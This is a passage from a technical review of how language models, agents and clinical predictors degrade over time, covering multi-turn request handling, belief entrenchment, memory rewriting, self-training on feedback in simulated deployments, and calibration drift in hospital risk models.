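A wrong assumption in a₂ can therefore affect every later reply. The context records who wrote each message, but not which parts of a reply were guesses.

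Suppose a user asks a model what lunch will cost for a training day and, when asked how many people are coming, answers 12 per session. The model takes this to mean 12 people in all, assumes £15 a head and gives a total of £180. When the user says lunch is £10 a head, the model changes the total to £120. The user then mentions that there are three sessions, but the model keeps the total at £120, replying that the same 12 people will attend all three and eat once. When the user adds that the caterer takes 10% off orders of more than 30 meals, the model replies that an order of 12 doesn't qualify.

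The user wanted 36 meals at £9, or £324. The last two details supported that reading, since someone ordering 12 meals would have little reason to mention a discount on more than 30. A reader who saw all the details at once would probably have reached the correct reading. The model's replies instead fitted each new detail to the first misreading.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when a request arrives gradually. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, school arithmetic, captioning tables and summarising documents. They split each instruction into pieces that together contained the same information. One arithmetic problem, about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs while some melt, became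 five short messages.

A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the model under test gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. In two comparison conditions, the models received either the original instruction or a bulleted list of all the pieces in a single message. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, with ten runs for each instruction and condition.

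Models given the pieces as a single list scored, on average, 95.1% as high as with the original instruction, so splitting the instruction lost little information. Revealing the pieces over several turns cut performance by 39% on average. Models that were strong at the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined about as much as small ones.

The models mainly became less reliable. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). Good runs scored 16% lower than with complete instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did depended partly on chance differences early in the conversation. The gap was still about 30 points when the randomness of text generation was set to its minimum.

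On the code and arithmetic tasks, conversations in which the model first gave a full answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, because the models chose when to answer and may have answered early on different kinds of problem.

Newer models still lose performance on this test. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) scored five models from 0 to 1 on 627 instructions. Revealing each instruction in pieces lowered the average score by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions, but its score dropped more than GPT-5.6 Luna's.

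It is hard to tell from these figures how much models have improved since 2025. GPT-4o's drop works out at about 0.28 in Laban and colleagues' results and 0.193 here, so the change of set-up made a bigger difference than the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Luna.

Scores also fall on real patients' questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on a patient's first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. Later questions may be harder, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison on identical requests. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that letting models look up documents improved their answers but did not remove the drop. Splitting a question also changed which documents the search found.

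### Why the models don't recover

The drop has at least three possible explanations. Models may lose information as the context grows. They may keep the information but fail to revise an answer they have already given. Or their training may favour answering immediately, because it rewards the next reply instead of the outcome of the whole conversation.

Models lose information in long conversations. In Laban and colleagues' summarising task, which added two documents each turn, 20% of the citations in the eighth turn's summaries were to the newest documents, compared with 8% to those from the second and third turns. But length can't explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable when a request came in only two pieces. The same models showed no clear drop in performance when they translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time. New sentences add to a translation without changing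 the earlier part, so the problem seems to arise when new information requires the model to revise its answer.

Laban and colleagues also tried restating all the details in one last message. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% in the split conversation, 76.6% after the restatement and 90.9% with the bulleted list alone. The restatement closed only about half of the gap. It should have closed all of it if the model had only lost track of the facts, so something in the earlier conversation was still lowering the score.

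Li and colleagues tested whether the model's own replies were the cause. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose by 0.027. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 when they repeated the word to match each original reply's length, so the content of the replies mattered, not just their length.

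The small average gain combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, blanking the replies fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations but made 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail. It raised scores for tool calls by 0.223 and lowered them for code by 0.133, perhaps because earlier code was useful to build on. Some of the fixes were probably luck. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 edits to single replies, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

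Blanking the replies removes good work along with bad guesses, so the average gain understates the harm that bad guesses do. But the gain is only about a seventh of the average drop, which suggests that models also have trouble combining facts from separate messages, whatever the replies in between contain.

A model's past errors have a similar influence in long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) used a task in which each step depended only on recent results. The model performed better when it could see fewer of its own past turns, but prompting it to check its work did not fully solve the problem.

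Retraining can remove most of the drop. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five models with 3 to 14 billion weights in two stages. The models first learned to hold back an answer until they had enough information, and then to match their answers at the end of a split conversation to those they gave when shown the bulleted list. A Llama model with 8 billion weights solved 44.7% of the split arithmetic problems before training, 55.6% after the first stage and 71.7% after both, compared with 71.5% from the list before training. Across the five models, training closed 75–100% of the gap, whereas prompts that told the models to wait helped little.

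Chen and colleagues conclude that the models already had the necessary ability and that the problem is their behaviour. The results support this for arithmetic, and further training on a small number of examples recovered most of the loss on database queries and tool calls. The results don't show that rewards for the next reply created the habit, because the experiment didn't vary those rewards. The reward explanation is also compatible with models being poor at revision, since training that favours early answers could leave them with little practice at changing those answers. The simulated users were also cooperative, and only a small extra test included users who gave a wrong number and later corrected it.

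### When a change of belief is predictable

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that, unlike these tests, doesn't need a correct answer to score against. It relies on the rule that a forecaster who updates properly can't expect their belief to move in a particular direction on average. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and is waiting for news that will change this to either 90% or 40%. The forecaster must give these two results probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, because 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70. A forecaster who expected to end up above 70% on average should have raised the estimate already.

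To test this rule, He and colleagues fit a line through many pairs of starting beliefs and later changes:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error

Here b is the starting belief, from 0 to 1, and Δb is the change after further reasoning. The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. Proper updating gives a score of zero. With a score of 0.1, beliefs that start at 90% rise an average of 8 points more than beliefs that start at 10%. He and colleagues call this pattern belief entrenchment.

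The experiments tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, contested opinions from an online debating forum and judgments about whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed at each step. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 scores were positive, with averages of 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper acceptance and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference overall. When a model debated a copy of itself about a forecast, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, although those estimates also appear noisier.

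A positive score is a sign of faulty updating but doesn't identify the fault. The later beliefs may be too extreme, or the starting beliefs may have been too cautious. A reasoner that applies Bayes' rule correctly to wrong hypotheses can also change its beliefs in a direction an outsider could predict. Random mistakes by the judging model are less of a concern, because overestimating the starting belief makes the later change look smaller, which lowers the score.

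For forecasts, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions, which suggests that the later beliefs were often too extreme. This link did not appear for paper decisions. The experiments covered only the models' own reasoning, so they don't show how the models would respond to new outside evidence.

Language models can also change their beliefs too easily. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's stated belief, and the action it chooses through a software tool, before and after other material fills the context. Some of this material comes from another agent trying to persuade the model, and some is text the model reads for a task. Comparing actions as well as statements can show when a model's statements change but its behaviour doesn't. But a change in belief is not always a mistake, because the material may contain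 good reasons for it.

### Memories that get worse with rewriting

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps with software tools. Agents often keep a written memory of lessons from finished tasks, and in some designs the model rewrites the whole memory after each task. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a run in which one rewrite destroyed most of the memory, a failure they call context collapse. After 60 updates, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next update cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no memory.

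Their remedy stores each lesson as a separate item. The model proposes new items, and ordinary code adds them and merges duplicates, so no single rewrite can erase everything. On AppWorld, a test that uses simulated everyday apps, the method raised an agent's average score from 42.4% to 59.5%, with no feedback beyond signals such as whether its code ran. But storing lessons separately doesn't prevent the model from adding bad ones. Without reliable feedback, the method lowered accuracy on a task of labelling financial documents from 70.7% to 67.3%.

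Memories can also get worse gradually. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without a memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only ten of the 19. When it processed all the solutions together in each update, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds. Both methods used the same solutions, so the damage came from revising the memory one puzzle at a time.

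A larger test used 33 puzzles and ten runs. Accuracy was 58.5% without a memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. The researchers chose puzzles that the model could solve without a memory, which may have inflated the 58.5% figure but can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues distinguish this from forgetting in weights because the set of tasks stayed the same while the lessons became distorted. The model sometimes grouped unrelated puzzles or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. For example, "rotate the shape" might be correct for one family of puzzles but misleading as a general rule. When the puzzles were too similar, the lessons applied to little beyond those examples.

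Newer models with full control over their own memory showed a similar rise and fall:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Highest accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some decline from the highest of many noisy scores is likely by chance, so it is more informative to compare the final scores with scores without memory. In that comparison, the final memory still helped Claude Sonnet 5, made no difference to GLM 5.2 and harmed the other two models.

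Agents did better when they kept raw records of past tasks than when they were forced to summarise them. Agents that could choose mostly kept the records and were about twice as accurate as those that had to summarise after every round. But raw records keep growing, so an agent in long use will eventually need some way to condense them.

### Errors that agents copy from their own records

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) examines agents that retrieve raw records of similar past tasks, including mistakes, and tend to repeat what they find. If an agent copies a mistake and stores the result, its memory then holds two examples of the mistake that it can copy later. Replacing the agent's stored attempts with correct ones immediately improved its performance. When the researchers put errors into a driving agent's starting memory, its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks,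 even though it added no new records.

A bad rule may return even after it is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which a stored rule influences an agent's actions, the actions enter its records, and the model derives the same rule from those records again. The paper's alternative keeps the records but writes new guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. This prevents direct reuse of a bad rule, although its effects can still reach later tasks through the records.

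The experiments compared several kinds of memory on simulated household tasks. With Llama 4 Scout, the success rate was 29.3% without memory, 41.6% with raw records, 42.7% with stored rules and 33.3% with both records and rules. Temporary guidance raised it to 54.7%. But with Gemma 4 31B, storing both records and rules beat records alone in two of three tests, so more memory doesn't always make an agent worse. The only evidence for the loop itself is associations between earlier and later rules.

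New benchmarks test such memories over sequences of tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) compares agents that keep the full transcript, edit a notepad or use software that extracts and retrieves memories for them. It averages five runs, which may use different task orders, to reduce the influence of a lucky order. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL as using controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test whether agents can combine lessons from several tasks.

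*SCLATE* (2026) ran complete agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with different memory systems over sequences that span days to weeks. It found that models differ widely in how they use the same memory, as Llama and Gemma did in Wang and colleagues' tests. A developer who changes the model therefore has to retest the memory, even if the memory software stays the same.

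## Simulated deployments lasting weeks to a year

An agent that saves a bad lesson in its memory can repeat the mistake in later tasks. Training an agent on its own work can write the same mistake into its weights, but the damage may take weeks to appear. Most tests of updating methods end long before that. They compare a model's scores on a fixed benchmark before and after one or a few rounds of training. If each round destroyed 1% of the model's remaining skill, a 50-question benchmark would probably miss the loss after a few rounds. Only about 55% of the skill would remain after 60 rounds, and less than 3% after 365.

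Fixed training data also leaves out a feedback loop. When a model learns from its own work, each update changes its later attempts, which supply the data for the next update. A simulated deployment includes this loop because the model works and trains through many simulated days. Researchers record the true outcomes and can rerun the same weeks with one part of the system changed.

### Working by day and training at night

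Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran 127 simulated deployments, most of them for 14 days and the longest for a year. The main experiments used a Qwen model with 600 million weights, small enough for a phone, as a shopping assistant. Each day had five steps:

1. The model attempts 30 requests in WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. An attempt ends when the model buys something or after 15 steps.
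2. A simulated user reacts to each attempt.
3. A judge decides which attempts become lessons.
4. Overnight, the system trains a small adapter on the new lessons and replays recent ones. The original weights stay fixed.
5. In the morning, the model takes an exam of 50 requests that it never trains on. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well its purchases match the requests.

The first experiment compared four judges with no training at all. All the runs started at about 13.

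| Judge | Evidence it uses | Average score on day 14 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score | 63 | 0.2 |
| User's stated verdict | The type of reaction, read without error | 42 | 23 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 | 12 |
| The model itself, hearing the user | The same, plus the user's words | 23 | 17 |
| No training | None | 14 | 2 |

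When the model was judged by the true outcome, its exam score rose from about 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Most of this gain came from learning to complete a purchase, so the results may not carry over to subtler skills. The untrained model bought something on 19% of the exam tasks and usually ran out of steps on the rest. After 14 days it bought something on 99%, but its purchases matched the requests slightly less well, scoring 63 out of 100 instead of 67. The exam score is the share of tasks with a purchase multiplied by this match score.

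Very few lessons were enough to teach this. With the stated verdict, each run produced at most seven lessons in two weeks, none of them a failed attempt, yet three of the five runs reached 54 to 61. The other two stayed close to where they started.

### A model that judges itself

Self-judging runs declined only after the first week, so a one-week study would have missed it. At day 7, the runs in which the model judged itself without hearing the user averaged 55, not far behind the runs judged by the true outcome. By day 14 they averaged 27. Every self-judging run, with or without the user's words, scored lower on day 14 than on day 7.

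Kongsilp then ran the version in which the model judged itself, with input from the user, for a full simulated year. The five runs peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of them at 0. The single year-long run judged by the true outcome ended at 61.

Changing how the adapter stored what it learned didn't prevent the decline. Kongsilp tried four designs, including one that halved the learning rate every four days and one that started a new adapter every two days and froze the older ones. Their averages fell from between 46 and 53 on day 7 to between 26 and 38 on day 14.

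Learning from failed attempts is a likely cause, because 17–47% of the attempts that the self-judges accepted were failures. As in majority-vote training, the model's own mistakes could pass its own test. But the comparison with the true outcome is imperfect, because the model could retry rejected attempts under every other judge. A successful retry added an extra kind of training that favoured the second attempt over the first. Kongsilp didn't test the true outcome with retries or self-judging without them. Larger models may also judge their own work better than one with 600 million weights.

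### Reading the user's reactions

Kongsilp's alternative was a separate model that evaluates the user's reaction. It receives the request, the user's words and what the user does next, but never the result. It outputs yes, no or unclear, and unclear reactions aren't used to train the shopping model. The separate model's weights stay frozen, so training the shopping model can't change the standard used to judge it.

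The first version of this reader learned from satisfaction labels on real chats. Kongsilp tested it with a simulated user who either said plainly how the purchase had gone or said nothing. After 14 days its runs averaged 40, compared with 16 for self-judging in the same experiment and 62 for the true outcome. Four of the five runs scored between 34 and 59.

For the second version, a larger language model labelled a wider range of reactions. The simulated user also became more realistic, sometimes giving up politely, answering vaguely or moving on without comment. Two runs reached 55 and 57, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one of these, a shopper asked for loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the top score with 92% confidence,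 so the model trained on the failed attempt as a good example.

Each of the three runs had learned from between one and three such reactions that night. After a model had learned not to buy, nearly all its attempts failed, and it also learned from some of those failures because they received polite thanks. Failed attempts made up 96–100% of everything these runs learned from.

The third version scores a reaction only if it first classifies it as a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it also recognised only 59% of plain acceptances as approval, down from 70%. This comparison makes the third version look somewhat better than it is, because Kongsilp designed it after seeing the earlier failure, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to one of the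 simulated user's polite give-ups.

Four of the five runs with the third version scored 53 to 60 on day 14. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night. Kongsilp extended all five runs to 60 days. The four good runs slowly declined, to 36 to 44 on day 30 and 9 to 22 on day 60, while the true outcome still averaged about 62.

The lessons in the fading runs were clean, with only 2–10% failures, but these runs received only about two a day, compared with about 20 for runs that learned from the true outcome. Scarcity alone doesn't obviously explain the fading, because runs in the earlier experiments held their gains for two weeks on even fewer lessons. Kongsilp proposes testing whether scarcity is the cause by limiting runs that learn from the true outcome to two lessons a day.

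The amount of repetition may also explain the fade, though the experiments don't show whether it did. The nightly replay held about 40 to 50 lessons, so each lesson stayed in training for at least 20 nights at two lessons a day, but only two or three nights at 20 a day.

### When the user cannot see the result

Users can only report what they know. Kongsilp tested this on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent changes bookings or orders in a database the customer can't see. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the customer. The agents trained for 30 days on airline and retail requests, and their exams also included telecom requests, which they had never practised.

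About 80% of the conversations that the third reader accepted as lessons were failures. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights, then thanked it and said that was everything, even though the agent hadn't completed the task. The reader understood the customer correctly, but the customer was wrong about the result.

Before any training, the reader accepted 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. Successes were rare, so these rates would produce almost as many wrong lessons as correct ones. If an agent completes 11 of 100 retail tasks, about five lessons would be wrong and five or six correct. For airline requests, the reader accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures, possibly because the right response to some airline requests is to refuse them, which gives the customer little reason to be grateful.

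An agent with 1.7 billion weights fell from completing 23% of the exam tasks to 4% when it learned from customers' reactions. With the true outcome as judge, it still fell from 23% to 13%, even though every lesson was correct:

| Type of request | Day 0 | Day 30 with the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (practised) | 28% | 35% |
| Retail (practised) | 11% | 6% |
| Telecom (never practised) | 32% | 10% |

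Nearly three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline requests, where the agent succeeded more often. Learning only from successes may therefore narrow a model towards what it already does well, which is a form of forgetting. The evidence is limited, because each condition had only three runs, there was no comparison with an untrained model, and each airline task counted for five percentage points of the score. The drop on telecom is large enough to take seriously, but the drop on retail could be due to chance.

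### How much the bad lessons explain

Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation was −0.61 without the runs that used the true outcome. Among the self-judging runs alone, this share only weakly separated good runs from bad ones, so much of the pattern comes from differences between judges.

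The correlation is also partly circular, because a model that is getting worse gives its judge more failures to accept. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of successful attempts and 5% of failed ones. If the model succeeds on 60 of 100 attempts, the judge accepts 36 successes and 2 failures, so about 5% of the lessons are bad. If the model succeeds on only 10, the judge accepts 6 successes and an average of 4.5 failures, so 43% are bad even though the judge is just as accurate.

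Results from the first night avoid most of this problem, because all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never received a lesson. A single failure could do so much damage because these runs learned from at most six attempts on the first night.

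Kongsilp wrote the simulated shopper, and real users may be more or less polite, so these rates don't show how often collapse would happen in real use.

### Changing facts and changing domains

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods of updating one Qwen model with 8 billion weights. Its sequences are much shorter than Kongsilp's, with three to six rounds of updating in the main tests, but they cover months of changes to Wikipedia and six years of company filings.

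In the Wikipedia test, the model learned 500 changed facts each month and then answered questions about changed and unchanged facts. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, scored highest on changed facts but lowered the score on unchanged ones from 0.32 to 0.26. A form of self-distillation that uses the model's previous version as the teacher lowered the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, adapted best of the methods that update weights.

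Some of the apparent damage came from the test. Many of the "changed facts" were only formatting edits, and the scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers. When the researchers filtered the facts and allowed partial credit, self-distillation no longer lowered the model's score on unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the model the changed ones either. GRPO still raised the score on the final month's changes, from 0.17 for the original model to about 0.22. Because the researchers changed both the data and the scoring, it's unclear which had caused the apparent harm.

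GRPO did badly when the reward was noisy. In the company-filings test, the model read an annual report and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Many things besides the report affect a share price, so training often rewarded a prediction that was right by luck, even though the recorded price changes were accurate. GRPO's accuracy fell on both past and future years.

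Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years, compared with about 50% for the untrained model. But each year's test set had only 50 filings, so a single year's score could easily be off by more than ten points.

### Learning online from checked outcomes

The results of these studies are more consistent about which feedback to use than about the best way to update. The clearest gains come from feedback checked by a program or against a known answer. In *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to follow a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. A verifier scored the agent's replies, and the system updated the agent's weights while the agent kept working. The best method raised the pass rate from 27% to 75%. Putting examples from earlier conversations into the prompt instead gave a pass rate of 24% and caused about twice as much forgetting.

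Even with a verifier, updating could become unstable. The system stored past attempts and reused them in later updates. With one reinforcement-learning method, raising the maximum age of these attempts to 25 updates improved results, but raising it to 50 made training collapse. Older attempts came from earlier versions of the model, so they matched its current behaviour less closely. The experiment covered only 100 conversations, too few to reveal the kind of slow decline Kongsilp found.

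More informative feedback also helps an agent that keeps notes instead of changing its weights. In *Learning on the Job*, an agent handled banking requests from a benchmark in the same family as Kongsilp's customer-service test. Its success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. When the agent knew only that it had failed, it could record what to avoid but could not guess at the right action. The benchmark's feedback had no errors, and the agent met each task four times, so the gains are probably larger than they would be with real customers and new requests.

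Accurate feedback doesn't guarantee much learning, even in larger models. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested agents on 120 sequences of five related work assignments. The agents had saved notes, but their weights were fixed. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments. Across 17 systems, detailed feedback and a second attempt after each failure raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points, though the extra attempt alone may explain some of that gain.

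Other systems learn from feedback that nobody has checked in this way. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains personal agents on users' repeated questions, corrections and explicit comments, and Cursor's live reinforcement learning also relies on users' reactions. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) turns written feedback from the environment into lessons and trains the model on them, updating its weights. Performance improved consistently over successive rounds. Kongsilp's results suggest that developers of such systems should regularly compare a sample of accepted lessons with the true outcomes, especially for work that users can't easily check.

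### Models that write their own training material

Training on an accurate signal preserves only the skills that the signal measures. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes its own training material about it, called a self-edit. For factual passages, the self-edit is usually a list of implications. The system trains a separate copy of the model on each of several self-edits and tests each copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. It then trains the model to write more self-edits like the best one.

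The reward comes from known answers and works well for a single update. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Also training on implications it had written itself raised this to 39.7%, and learning to write better implications raised it to 47.0%.

The reward doesn't measure whether the model still remembers earlier passages. When Zweiger and colleagues applied eight self-edits in a row, performance on the earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, continued for 100 passages with a similar model and found much greater damage. Their own method lets the model choose which layers to update, and they tested it with and without a penalty for forgetting:

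| Method | Accuracy just after each passage | Accuracy on earlier passages after all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's procedure | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Choosing layers, rewarded for new learning only | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Choosing layers, also penalised for forgetting | 35.4% | 20.5% |

The penalty helped, but even the best version did worse on the earlier passages than a model that had never been updated. Always updating the last ten layers gave 20.1%, so most of the best version's advantage in retention didn't depend on learning which layers to update.

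A system can also test each update before keeping it. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) adds a gate to SEAL that shrinks or rejects an update if it does too much damage to earlier learning. Hoy and Celik compared three measures of damage: wrong answers to earlier questions, lower confidence, and change in the model's predictions. Counting wrong answers gave the best results, although the overall change in predictions was similar with all three. This ranking is tentative because the sequences had only eight edits and the main results come from the better of two evaluations for each gate.

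Another approach is to change how the updates combine. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) studies methods that change individual facts in a model's weights. After 10,000 edits, making them one at a time worked far less well than making them all together. The paper gives a sequential method that, after each edit, produces exactly the same model as one batch of all the edits so far. For this kind of edit, at least, a long series of updates doesn't have to cause more damage than a single large one.

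## Studies of predictors in use: drift and feedback

Records of real predictors cover much longer periods than simulations do, although researchers can't rerun the same weeks with real patients or factory orders. Some of the longest records come from hospitals, where a risk model often stays unchanged for years. These hospital records show how quickly a model goes out of date without updates.

### Hospital models lose calibration before ranking

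Hospitals use risk models to estimate the chance that a patient will die, develop an infection or suffer kidney damage. Researchers judge these models partly by how well they rank patients, usually with a score called the AUROC or c-statistic. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The score does not measure calibration, which is how closely the estimated risks match actual event rates. If better care halves every patient's risk, a previously accurate model that isn't updated still ranks patients in the same order, but its estimates are double the true risks.

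In a 2017 study, Sharon Davis and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict kidney injury among patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested them on admissions up to 2012. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) report in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that the c-statistic stayed near 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. The share of patients with a kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model whose average estimate stayed at 7.7% would by then have overestimated the risk by about a quarter.

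The gap was larger for EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Predictions rose partly because patients were older, and mortality fell possibly because surgery and anaesthesia had improved. The c-statistic moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that checked only how well the model ranked patients by risk would have missed the growing error.

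Calibration also drifts in some newer models. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on later ones. None of the AUROCs changed significantly. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at one hospital and slightly for sepsis at the other, but not for kidney injury at either.

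At the first hospital, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. Staff would have received about ten alerts per case instead of seven. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues link the rise to patient records that contained more observations each year. They found no significant loss of net benefit, a measure that subtracts a penalty for false alarms from the value of correct ones. But at the hospital's sepsis threshold of about 2.7%, the standard formula counts a false alarm as only 1/36 of a detected case. Five more false alarms per 100 patients therefore lower net benefit as much as one more missed case per 730 patients or so. Nurses who have to answer the alarms may give them more weight.

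A model can lose calibration when it is moved to another hospital, just as it can over time. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a 2026 study of thyroid cancer, reports an AUROC close to 0.90 at a new hospital but a calibration slope of 0.304. A slope of 1 means the estimates are spread correctly, and a lower slope means they are too extreme. At 0.304, an estimate of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 66%, ignoring any overall shift. The new hospital also had 61% as many events as the model predicted.

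Simpler models sometimes keep their calibration better. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression had calibration slopes of about 1, the ideal value, on later patients, compared with 0.88–0.93 for models built from decision trees. But logistic regression was poorly calibrated in a study of dialysis patients, with a slope as high as 1.567. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) concludes that using few variables and recalibrating locally matter more than a complex design when moving a model between hospitals. It also cites an earlier review which found that studies of kidney-injury models seldom reported calibration.

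### A sepsis model that a hospital switched off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of medical-records software. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and therefore the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. This concept drift caused many false alarms. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite reports that the alert rate more than doubled.

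The pandemic affected other models differently. At one of the two German hospitals, the sepsis model missed fewer cases during the pandemic without producing more false alarms. At the other, alerts had begun to rise before the pandemic. So the Michigan case shows that a sudden change in patients can make a sepsis model unusable, but not that it usually does.

Faster retraining might not have helped. A model needs confirmed diagnoses to learn a new relation, and there were few in the first weeks. Once COVID-19 patients became rarer, the model would also have had to return to the old relation.

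### What the 91% figure measures

The widely quoted claim that 91% of machine-learning models get worse with age comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which simulated the use of frozen models on historical data. The study used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four hospital clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. It tested four kinds of model on each dataset, for 128 combinations.

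For each simulated deployment, the researchers picked a random date, trained a model on the previous year's data, and divided its error on later data by its error at the time of training. They observed degradation in 91% of the combinations. That figure is a share of combinations, not of models that companies or hospitals use, and it doesn't measure how much the error increased. Many of the combinations are also closely related, because 26 of the 32 data sets came from airports and the stock market.

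The selection of data also affects the result, and a broader sample of predictors might give a higher or lower figure. Vela and colleagues excluded data with abrupt changes, and those changes would have caused more failures. But they included share prices, which can move outside the range of the training data, and models built from decision trees cannot predict values outside that range.

On the same weather data, a neural network began to fail after a year of good predictions, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. The typical error of some models stayed low while their worst errors grew. When the researchers trained the neural network on three months of weather instead of a full year, its errors rose and fell much more strongly with the seasons.

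Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon, and that changes in the data can trigger it but not fully explain it. This claim needs qualification, because a frozen model always gives the same output for the same input. A systematic rise in its error must therefore come from a change in the inputs or in their relation to the outcome. The difference between the two weather models shows that some models tolerate the same change much better than others.

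### Frozen, retrained and continuously updated models on the same data

The ageing studies do not show how much updating would have helped. To find out, researchers need to run different versions of a model on the same data. *When to Retrain* (2026) distinguishes models that stay frozen between full retrains from models that also get a small update after every labelled example.

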